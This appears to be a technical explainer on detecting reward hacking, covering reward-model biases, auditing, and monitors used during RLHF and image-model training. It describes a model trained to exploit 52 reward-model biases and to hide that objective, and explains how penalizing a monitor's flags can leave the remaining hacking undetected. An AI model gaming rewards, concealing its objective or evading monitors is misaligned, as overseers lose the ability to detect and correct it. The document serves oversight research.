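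The reward that caused a habit may itself have an underlying cause. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* trained reward models on different base language models while controlling for the source and amount of preference data.

The 2026 paper found that the reward models still inherited value biases from their base models, so collecting new preference data may not remove these biases.

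The fourth step can also mislead if the fine-tuning data already contains the habit. The habit will then persist after the developers remove the reward, and they may wrongly conclude that the reward was harmless. The comparison should therefore start from the same data and model version, and measure how much the habit grows instead of whether it is present.

### Searching a reward model for biases

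Developers can also examine a reward model before anyone trains a generator on it. Wang and colleagues automated this. A language model looks at sampled answers and their scores and proposes features that might explain the scores. They test each feature with rewritten pairs and keep the features that the reward model favours but a language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, marks down. Another language model then suggests variations on these features, and the cycle repeats.

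They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on a leading reward model benchmark. The search produced 17 candidate biases across seven of 20 topics, and 10 held up on new prompts. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about political opinions. The search started from a typo in one sampled answer and moved from typing errors to repeated words, then to extra spaces, and finally to triple spaces.

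Another candidate, a preference for quotations from named officials about events that never happened, turned out to be part of a broader bias toward invented details. When the researchers added such details to answers about fictitious events, the score rose by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the invented version only 15.6% of the time.

A generator may never learn some of these biases. If it almost never outputs three spaces in a row, for example, the reward has little to reinforce. Invented details are a more realistic danger because language models produce them even when they aren't rewarded for it.

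The problem extends beyond Skywork. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and a bias toward the styles of particular models.

He and colleagues used their explanations to repair reward models. They added suspect features, such as padding and needlessly polished wording, to answers people had rejected, then retrained the reward models on the results. For RM-Mistral-7B, accuracy on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on knowing the biases.

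### Rubrics that reproduce a reward model's choices

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, a method from OpenAI that summarizes a reward model as a written grading guide, or rubric. ARGO gives the rubric to a language-model judge and searches for the wording that makes the judge agree most closely with the reward model. It minimizes the average KL divergence between the two models' probabilities that the first of two answers is better. If the reward model's probability is 80%, the divergence is 0.09 nats when the judge's is 60% and 0.33 nats when the judge's is 40%.

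Each round of the search has four steps:

1. A language model writes candidate rubrics.
2. The judge applies each rubric to pairs of answers, and its agreement with the reward model becomes the rubric's score.
3. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring rubrics more probable.
4. The results of earlier attempts go into the prompt for the next round.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models. One learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for the first favoured concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" were present, a confident tone, and accepting the user's premise. It also included a note that the reward model might penalize excessive caution. The rubric for the second favoured direct answers and short refusals, and penalized invented details. The two groups saw different prompts and answers,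 so the contrast doesn't come only from their preferences.

ARGO also showed that a reward model for web pages gave more weight to content and appearance than to whether the page worked. In one example, the model preferred a page with a better layout but broken buttons.

For the ordinary users, rubrics trained on the reward model's scores reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained directly on people's choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. If accuracy here means agreement with the reward model, as in their main results, the first group also had an advantage because it was trained on scores from the same model used to test it.

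Agreement of 76% leaves many choices unexplained, and rare quirks are the easiest to miss. If a bias toward goblins changes the outcome of 1% of comparisons, describing it in the rubric can raise agreement by at most one percentage point. ARGO is therefore better at finding broad tendencies, such as overconfidence, than at finding a single favoured word. Sodhi and colleagues also say they don't know whether deleting an unwanted criterion from a rubric and training on the result would produce a better model.

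### Features that preference data reward

A reward model can learn a bias from the human choices it is trained on, so some researchers study those choices directly. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses a preference dataset into written principles and uses AI annotators to evaluate them. In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues start instead from numerical differences between the answers.

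The method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such data into simpler parts, then describes each difference with about four active features out of 32. A language model names the features, and a logistic regression estimates how each one affects the chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

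The table gives some of the results from seven datasets, as changes in win rate in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, without criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
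| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

On average, the features achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance. In a sample where annotators had explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

These effects are correlations and can mislead, as the figure for sustainability shows. Most annotators in that dataset were politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest they rejected answers that mentioned sustainability because the topic was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to penalize the topic where it is relevant.

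LMArena users often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no significant loss on other tests. This is strong evidence that the original labels caused much of the reward model's bias, though the researchers didn't train a generator.

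*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds similar features into the reward model itself, so developers can trace each score to a few of them. That would make the scoring step of a matched comparison easier to interpret.

### Auditing a model trained to exploit 52 biases

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could work out what had caused a model's habits without being told. Its researchers trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams to investigate. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the task involved 52 biases and that not all the teams succeeded, even after tens of researcher-hours.

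In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing the 52 biases. They then sampled several answers to each prompt, counted how many of the relevant biases each answer exploited, and used DPO to favour the answers with the highest counts. Finally, they trained the model not to reveal its objective when questioned.

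The resulting habits seem unrelated. The model adds population figures in parentheses after the names of countries, writes numbers with unnecessary decimal places, recommends films and encourages people to vote. The researchers left five biases out of the DPO data, so the model had only read about them in the documents, but DPO made it exploit those more often as well.

This seriously complicates matched comparisons. An auditor searching the DPO data would not find a reward behind any of those five habits, because the model had generalized from other rewarded habits and from what it had read. The model generalized less well when it was fine-tuned on high-scoring answers without DPO.

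Before the last stage, an automated questioner could get the model to reveal its objective. Afterwards, it almost never could. Two indirect methods also failed, although they had revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from Anthropic's original model. But the model kept exploiting the biases at about the same rate, so an auditor could still count these habits even though the model hid the reason for them.

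Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model. One feature was active both when the model exploited several different biases and on the documents describing them. This suggests that the model had linked the habits internally. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers don't know whether finding it would have led an audit team to the objective.

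Kocher and colleagues look for changed habits without prompting the model with questions. They run a fine-tuned model and its original version on the same ordinary text and compare the scores each gives to every possible next word or word fragment. At each position, they record the words and fragments whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then count which were recorded most often across the text. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even where the text has nothing to do with food.

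In models with implanted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. The method needs access to both models' scores, but researchers don't need to have noticed the habit beforehand. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, on which researchers can compare such auditing tools.

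## Watching for signatures while training runs

A developer who checks the generator regularly during training may be able to stop or change the run, whereas auditors of a finished model have to explain habits that training has already established. Researchers have mostly tested the parts of such monitoring separately.

### A routine for each checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the generator saved partway through training. The monitor needs a fixed set of prompts that the generator never trains on. Before the run starts, the developer uses them to generate two sets of outputs from the reference model, with different random seeds. The differences between these sets show how much each measurement varies by chance. At every checkpoint, the routine has four steps:

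1. Generate outputs with the same prompts, seeds, resolution, file format and sampling settings.
2. Measure known signatures in these outputs and in the reference model's.
3. Score both sets with the training critic and with held-out critics.
4. Flag measurements that have moved further than chance would explain, and rises in the proxy score that the held-out critics don't confirm.

For images, the developer can divide the spectral power at each suspicious frequency by the median power at nearby frequencies. A pixel's saturation is (max − min)/max, where max and min are the largest and smallest of its red, green and blue values. To measure diversity, *GARDO* uses the image encoder DINOv3 to extract features from images made for the same prompt, then averages 1 − cos(e_i, e_j) over all pairs, where e_i and e_j are the features of two images. The monitor can count words, lists and repeated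 openings in text, and look for steady tones in the audio output for a silent input.

Fixed seeds make small changes easier to detect. Suppose saturation varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the average rises by 0.01 from one model to the other. With 500 unrelated images from each model, the standard error of the difference is 0.0063, so the rise is 1.6 standard errors. If images with the same prompt and seed correlate at 0.9 across the two models, comparing them in pairs reduces the standard error to 0.0020, and the same rise is 5 standard errors. Seeds help less with text, because one changed word alters everything the model writes after it.

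The table compares output measurements with signals from inside the critic or generator and with outside evaluation.

| Source of the signal | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Spectral peaks, saturation, diversity, word rates | Detects only features that someone measures |
| Critics | Unusual internal features, disagreement, spread of scores | Critics may share the same bias |
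| Generator | KL divergence, internal states | Shows change, which may be harmless |
| Outside evaluation | Benchmarks, human ratings | Slow, expensive and noisy |

### Outliers inside a reward model

An ordinary reward model can base its score on any detail of an answer. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built one that first compresses the answer into a short list of numbers, called its latent representation, and computes the score from those numbers alone. Training maximizes

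I(S; Y) − βI(X; S | Y),

where X is the text, S its latent representation and Y the human preference. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The second term penalizes details that remain in S but don't help to predict the preference, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The researchers compared answers from a language model before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 labelled the overoptimized ones, and most of these lay far from the original model's answers in InfoRM's latent space. The Cluster Separation Index (CSI) measures this shift in three steps:

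1. Group the new answers into clusters C_i and find the centre of each.
2. Find the distance d_i from each centre to the nearest answer by the original model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in its cluster and add the results, so that CSI = Σ|C_i|d_i.

For example, if 1,000 answers form one cluster whose centre is 0.5 from the nearest original answer, CSI is 500. If 100 of them move to a separate cluster whose centre is 8 from the nearest original answer, CSI rises to 900 × 0.5 + 100 × 8 = 1,250. Because CSI is a sum, comparing checkpoints requires the same number of answers from each.

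In a run that trained the generator with an ordinary reward model, CSI rose suddenly between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Across 16 datasets, sudden changes in CSI coincided with the appearance of outliers. InfoRM didn't supply the reward in that run, so it provided a separate check. But both reward models learned from the same human choices, so they could share biases from that data.

The researchers had GPT-4 label the samples using a list of known symptoms: excessive caution, departures from what the user wanted, and repetitive or meaningless text. The results therefore show that CSI responds to these fairly obvious failures, but not that it would detect subtler ones. The method also depends on the compressed representation, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal space were not necessarily overoptimized.

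Miao and colleagues propose stopping a run when the latest change in CSI is more than ten times the average of all earlier changes. This rule detects jumps but not steady drift. If CSI rises by 5 at every check, the ratio stays at 1 however far the answers have moved. The clustering method can also hide scattered outliers, because it puts isolated answers in a single "noise" group, which the published pseudocode treats as an ordinary cluster. If these answers lie in opposite directions, the group's centre may be close to normal answers.

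The follow-up by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, avoids clustering. It measures each answer's Mahalanobis distance from the original model's answers:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ)),

where s is the answer's latent representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the original answers' representations. This distance takes account of how much the original answers normally vary in each direction. Suppose the representation has two independent numbers with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A shift of 0.5 in the first gives a distance of 0.5, while the same shift in the second gives 5.

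If the original representations follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of seeing a distance at least that large by chance. The method flags an answer when this probability is below 0.01, and the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability is the share of answers flagged. With 128 numbers per representation, the best setting in the 2024 experiments, a typical original answer would have a distance of about 11.3, and the cutoff would be about 13.0. Even an unchanged model should have about 1% of its answers flagged, or more if the distribution has heavier tails than a normal one, so a developer should measure the baseline rate on fresh answers from the reference model.

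Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked had much larger distances than other answers. This evidence is broader than the first paper's, but it still depends on GPT-4's labels.

### Disagreement between critics

A monitor can also look for outputs that the training critic ranks much higher than other critics do. The method in *GARDO* gives each image an uncertainty score:

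U(x) = w(R(x)) − average of w(R_n(x)),

where R is the training critic, R_n are the auxiliary critics, and w is the share of other images in the batch that score lower. Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on the training critic, but 20% on one auxiliary critic and 30% on another. Its uncertainty is then 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. Using ranks allows comparison between critics with different scales.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 to write legible text in images, using text accuracy as the reward and the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward as auxiliary critics. They applied a KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of each batch. The table compares this with using no KL penalty and with applying the penalty to every image. All the tuned models trained for 600 steps.

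| Model | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 21.82 | 18.15 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.60 |

Without the penalty, text accuracy rose while diversity and the scores from both held-out critics fell, which is the pattern a monitor should flag. GARDO kept nearly all the gain in accuracy without those declines. The disagreement score doesn't account for all of this result, because GARDO also rewards diversity. Without that reward, the HPSv3 score was 9.22 and diversity was 19.89.

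The choice of held-out critic can affect whether a developer notices a problem during training. When the researchers trained on GenEval without a KL penalty, HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73 and diversity fell from 21.84 to 15.6, but CLIP's similarity score rose slightly, from 28.2 to 28.4.

The uncertainty score can identify the most suspicious images in a batch, but it can't show that the whole batch has deteriorated. Ties aside, the average rank within a batch is the same for every critic, so the average uncertainty is always zero. A checkpoint monitor should instead rank each new image among the reference model's images. If the new images score higher than 90% of the reference images on the training critic but only 30% on held-out critics, the gap is visible even when all the new images have the same flaw.

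GARDO also replaces its reference model with the current generator whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps. This lets training keep making progress, but the recorded divergence can stay small while the generator moves far from its starting point, so the monitor should measure divergence from the original model.

### When the critic's scores converge

Policy-gradient methods that compare outputs in groups already calculate the spread of scores in each group, so recording it takes almost no extra work. The spread of HPSv3's scores shrank as images became more alike. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes the same problem in text, where the critic often gives nearly identical scores to all the answers in a group late in training.

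In the same paper, answers with similar internal states in the generator tended to receive similar scores. A falling spread in scores may therefore mean that the generator is losing variety, but it can also mean that the generator is improving. Suppose a critic gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 95%, the variance falls from 0.25 to about 0.05, even if the answers remain varied. Measuring diversity directly helps distinguish the two cases.

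A small spread can also contribute to later hacking, because dividing by it magnifies tiny differences in score. *GARDO* tested this by training without the division or a KL penalty. Text accuracy was almost unchanged at 0.92, while HPSv3 improved from 8.11 to 8.32 and diversity from 18.15 to 19.37. HPSv3 and diversity remained well below the original model's values, so the magnified differences explain only a small part of the decline.

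A wide spread in scores doesn't prove that the critic is accurate either. *GARDO* cites RewardDance, which improves reward models by making them larger, and points out that larger models remain vulnerable to images unlike their training data. Such a critic could give widely different scores for the wrong reasons.

### Distance from a healthy model

Another approach compares whole collections of outputs. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, used FID to measure how far tuned image models had moved from one they considered healthy. FID summarizes each collection by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features in an image classifier:

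FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. FID therefore rises when the average picture changes, and also when the pictures become either less or more varied.

The researchers tuned SDXL on human preferences with a version of DPO for diffusion models. They varied β, the strength of the KL constraint, and treated the model with β = 2,000 as healthy. They also tested a correction that needs no retraining. It mixes the original and tuned models' predictions at each denoising step, giving the tuned model a weight of β/2,000. The table gives FID against the healthy model's images for 1,000 prompts.

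| β | Researchers' label | FID before correction | FID after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Severe hacking | 72.98 | 50.71 |
| 500 | Moderate hacking | 61.61 | 47.13 |
| 750 | Mild hacking | 50.04 | 48.43 |

FID ranks the three models in the expected order but barely separates mild hacking from normal variation. The mildly hacked images were slightly closer to the healthy model's images than the corrected images from the severe case were. Two sets of healthy images made from different seeds would also have an FID above zero, so a monitor should measure that baseline first.

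The labels are another problem, because they refer to how weakly the KL constraint held each model. The β = 500 model scored lower than the healthy model on both PickScore (0.2273 vs. 0.2313) and HPSv2 (0.2869 vs. 0.2921). FID therefore measured drift from the healthy model here, which may or may not involve reward hacking. A developer on a first run also has no healthy tuned model for comparison, and the distance from the original model will grow even if training works as intended.

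### Stopping when outside evaluation declines

A simpler rule, which doesn't require checking for signatures, is to stop training when an outside measure of quality keeps falling. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed one such rule, *EvalStop*, for computing platforms where many customers train models on shared processors. EvalStop ends a reinforcement-learning job after its evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeps the best checkpoint.

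All the training jobs were simulated. Each simulation had 200 jobs, 80% of which used reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the researchers designed 60% of that group to involve reward hacking. The table compares EvalStop with two simpler rules. Precision is the share of stopped jobs that involved hacking, and recall is the share of hacking jobs that the rule stopped.

| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
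|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines in evaluation (EvalStop) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss stops improving | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| 65% of planned training complete | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The false-positive rates seem to include jobs of other types, which never involved hacking. The last rule stops every reinforcement-learning job, so its false-positive rate among healthy reinforcement-learning jobs must be 100%, not 64.5%. Scaling EvalStop's rate in the same way gives about 2.3%, which is still low.

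The simulation's assumptions explain much of the result. In hacking jobs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, while in healthy jobs it kept rising apart from random noise. The training loss levelled off at similar times in both, so a rule based on loss alone was unlikely to distinguish them.

EvalStop did worse with noisier evaluations. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, precision was 91.3% and recall 88.9%. At 0.12, they fell to 81.1% and 69.6%. Precision also depends on how common hacking is. At the default noise level, it was 89.1% when only 20% of the reinforcement-learning jobs involved hacking.

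Waiting for two declines delays the alarm. If a job is evaluated every 15% of the way through training and peaks at 65%, its next evaluations come at 75% and 90%, so the rule stops it near the end. EvalStop saved 24.1% of the planned computing time with evaluations every 5%, 9.9% with evaluations every 15%, and 0.7% with evaluations every 30%.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the most important missing test is on records of real training runs. Some real runs may never show the decline that EvalStop needs. In the *Rent-Seeking Language Models* experiments, the gold score flattened under a KL penalty while the proxy score kept rising. Comparing the growth of the two scores could reveal such a case, which a rule that waits for two declines would miss.

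### How often an alarm is right

Even a fairly accurate monitor will raise many false alarms if hacking is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 checkpoints involve hacking. A monitor with 80% sensitivity detects 80 of them. If it also has a 20% false-positive rate, it flags 180 of the 900 healthy checkpoints. Only 80 of its 260 alarms, or about 31%, are correct.

A monitor that measures many things at once can easily reach such a false-positive rate. If it tracks 20 independent signatures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

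A second check can make the alarms much more useful. Suppose each alarm triggers a larger sample and a fresh held-out critic, which together detect 80% of the hacking cases that raised an alarm and wrongly confirm 5% of the healthy ones. They would confirm 64 real cases and 9 false ones, so about 88% of the confirmed alarms would be correct, but 36 of the original 100 cases would go undetected. The calculation assumes the two checks make independent errors. If both critics give high scores to saturated colours, the second will miss many of the same cases.

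Rare words create a different problem. As an illustration, suppose a word becomes more common by the same proportion as "goblin" first did in ChatGPT, and the share of responses containing it rises from 1 to 2.75 per 10,000. With n responses from each model, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√((0.0001 + 0.000275)/n).

The difference of 0.000175 equals three standard errors when the developer samples about 110,000 responses from each model. The developer would then expect about 11 uses from the old model and 30 from the new one. Even with this many responses, the observed difference would fall below three standard errors about half the time because of random variation. Detecting the rise 90% of the time would take about 224,000 responses from each model.

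Training produces many responses that the monitor can count with little extra work. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, each step produced 512 responses, so 110,000 responses would take about 215 steps. But the model changes during those steps, so the count would average over its behaviour at different stages. The monitor also needs an equally large sample from the reference model.

Searching for unknown habits requires a stricter threshold. If a monitor tracks 10,000 words whose real rates haven't changed, chance alone will make more than a dozen rise by over three standard errors. A second sample can remove most of these false alarms. Comparing the models' next-word scores, as *Diff Mining* does, also reduces the sampling problem, because it can detect a change in how likely a word is even if neither model has written it yet.

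### Where signatures fail

A signature may predate reward training, as with the lattices that some image generators produce regardless of the reward. Comparing outputs with those of the reference model removes much of this problem, but training can still amplify an old flaw for reasons unrelated to the reward.

Intended changes are harder to handle. A developer who trains an image model for photographic realism wants its colours and textures to change. A useful new ability can also resemble drift. *GARDO* trained a model to draw between one and nine objects, then tested it on ten. Its accuracy was 38%, compared with 1% for the original model. A correct picture of ten objects would be very unusual among the original model's outputs, so a monitor that treats every outlier as hacking could flag this improvement.

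The developer can reduce such errors by writing down the expected changes before training. If the goal is realism, lower saturation may be acceptable, but a new spectral peak would still need an explanation. Held-out critics and human ratings can help the developer judge unexpected changes.

Some hacking leaves no visible flaw. A language model can invent a study in clear, varied prose with no unusual words or formatting. Tracking word rates won't reveal this, and a preference model may make the same mistake as the generator. Detecting it requires questions with known answers, or a check of whether the cited study exists. In images, a missing object can leave colour, spectrum and diversity unchanged.

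The strongest objection to a list of signatures is that it can't include a flaw nobody has seen. General measures such as FID and Mahalanobis distance don't need a list, but they depend on the features they compare. InfoRM, for example, makes obvious hacking easier to find by discarding details that don't help predict human preferences. If a new verbal habit barely affects those preferences, InfoRM's latent representation may contain no trace of it.

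Signatures are therefore most useful for detecting known flaws early and choosing which outputs to examine. An absence of alarms is much weaker evidence that training is going well.

### Adding the monitor to the reward

Once a monitor can score a flaw, developers will want to penalize the flaw during training. If r(y) is the reward for output y and m(y) is the monitor's score for the flaw, the new reward is r(y) − γm(y), where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The generator can raise this reward by removing the flaw or by changing the flaw so that the monitor no longer detects it.

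Penalizing outputs that a monitor flags can reduce hacking while making the monitor worse at detecting the hacking that remains. At the optimum under a KL penalty, the monitor's penalty multiplies an output's probability by exp(−γm(y)/β), up to a normalizing constant, where m(y) is the monitor's score and γ and β are the weights on the monitor and KL penalties. Suppose the monitor gives a score of 1 to 90% of hacked outputs and 0 to the other 10% and to all healthy outputs. With γ/β = 3, the detectable hacked outputs become about 20 times less likely relative to the rest. The odds of hacking fall by about 86%, but the monitor now detects only 31% of the remaining hacked outputs.

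Miao and colleagues added their Mahalanobis distance to the training objective in this way, using r(y) − γD(y). With Llama 2 as the generator, GPT-4 preferred the penalized version in 39.2% of comparisons on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and the unpenalized version in 16.3%. On prompts asking for help, the figures were 28.2% and 24.2%. The rest were ties. The penalty seems to improve the answers, especially on the harmful prompts. But a low outlier rate after such training is no longer independent evidence of success, because the rate is calculated from the distance that the training directly reduced.

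Diversity raises the same issue in *GARDO*. The method multiplies the advantage of an above-average image by the distance between its DINOv3 features and those of the most similar image in its group. On the GenEval task, this raised the final diversity score from 19.98 to 24.95, above the original model's 21.84. The score also uses DINOv3 features, so the increase in variety should be checked with a different encoder or by human viewers.

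Training the critic can also affect a monitor. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* adds a loss that pushes the critic's scores apart within each group. This may give the generator a clearer signal, but a wide spread is then a weaker sign that the answers are varied. ArtifactReward, the critic that Hong and colleagues trained to detect artifacts, also needs a separate check once it becomes part of the reward.

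A monitor can lose some independence even if it is never part of the reward. Miao and colleagues suggest using CSI to choose training settings, and in their experiments the best settings also had the lowest CSI. But if a developer tries many settings and keeps the run with the lowest CSI, this favours runs in which CSI happens to miss the hacking. This selection pressure is much weaker than training on CSI directly, but it grows with the number of runs.

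Developers can monitor a run with some critics and keep others as an independent check. With six critics, for example, they could train on one, monitor the run with two, and save three for the final evaluation. If they later add one of the monitors to the reward, another critic can replace it. This rotation works best when the critics have different architectures and training data, unlike HPSv2 and PickScore.

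People should also inspect outputs at regular intervals, including some chosen at random and some on which the critics disagree most. The random outputs give a fair estimate of how common a flaw is, and the disputed ones help reviewers find rare failures. Reviewers should see many outputs from the same checkpoint together, so that repeated phrases and poses stand out.

Human inspection can miss rare flaws. If reviewers look for a particular flaw in 300 random outputs and don't find it, they can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1% of outputs, but they can't rule out that it affects 1 in 10,000. However, people can notice a problem that no existing measurement covers, and the developer can then add a measurement for it to the monitor.
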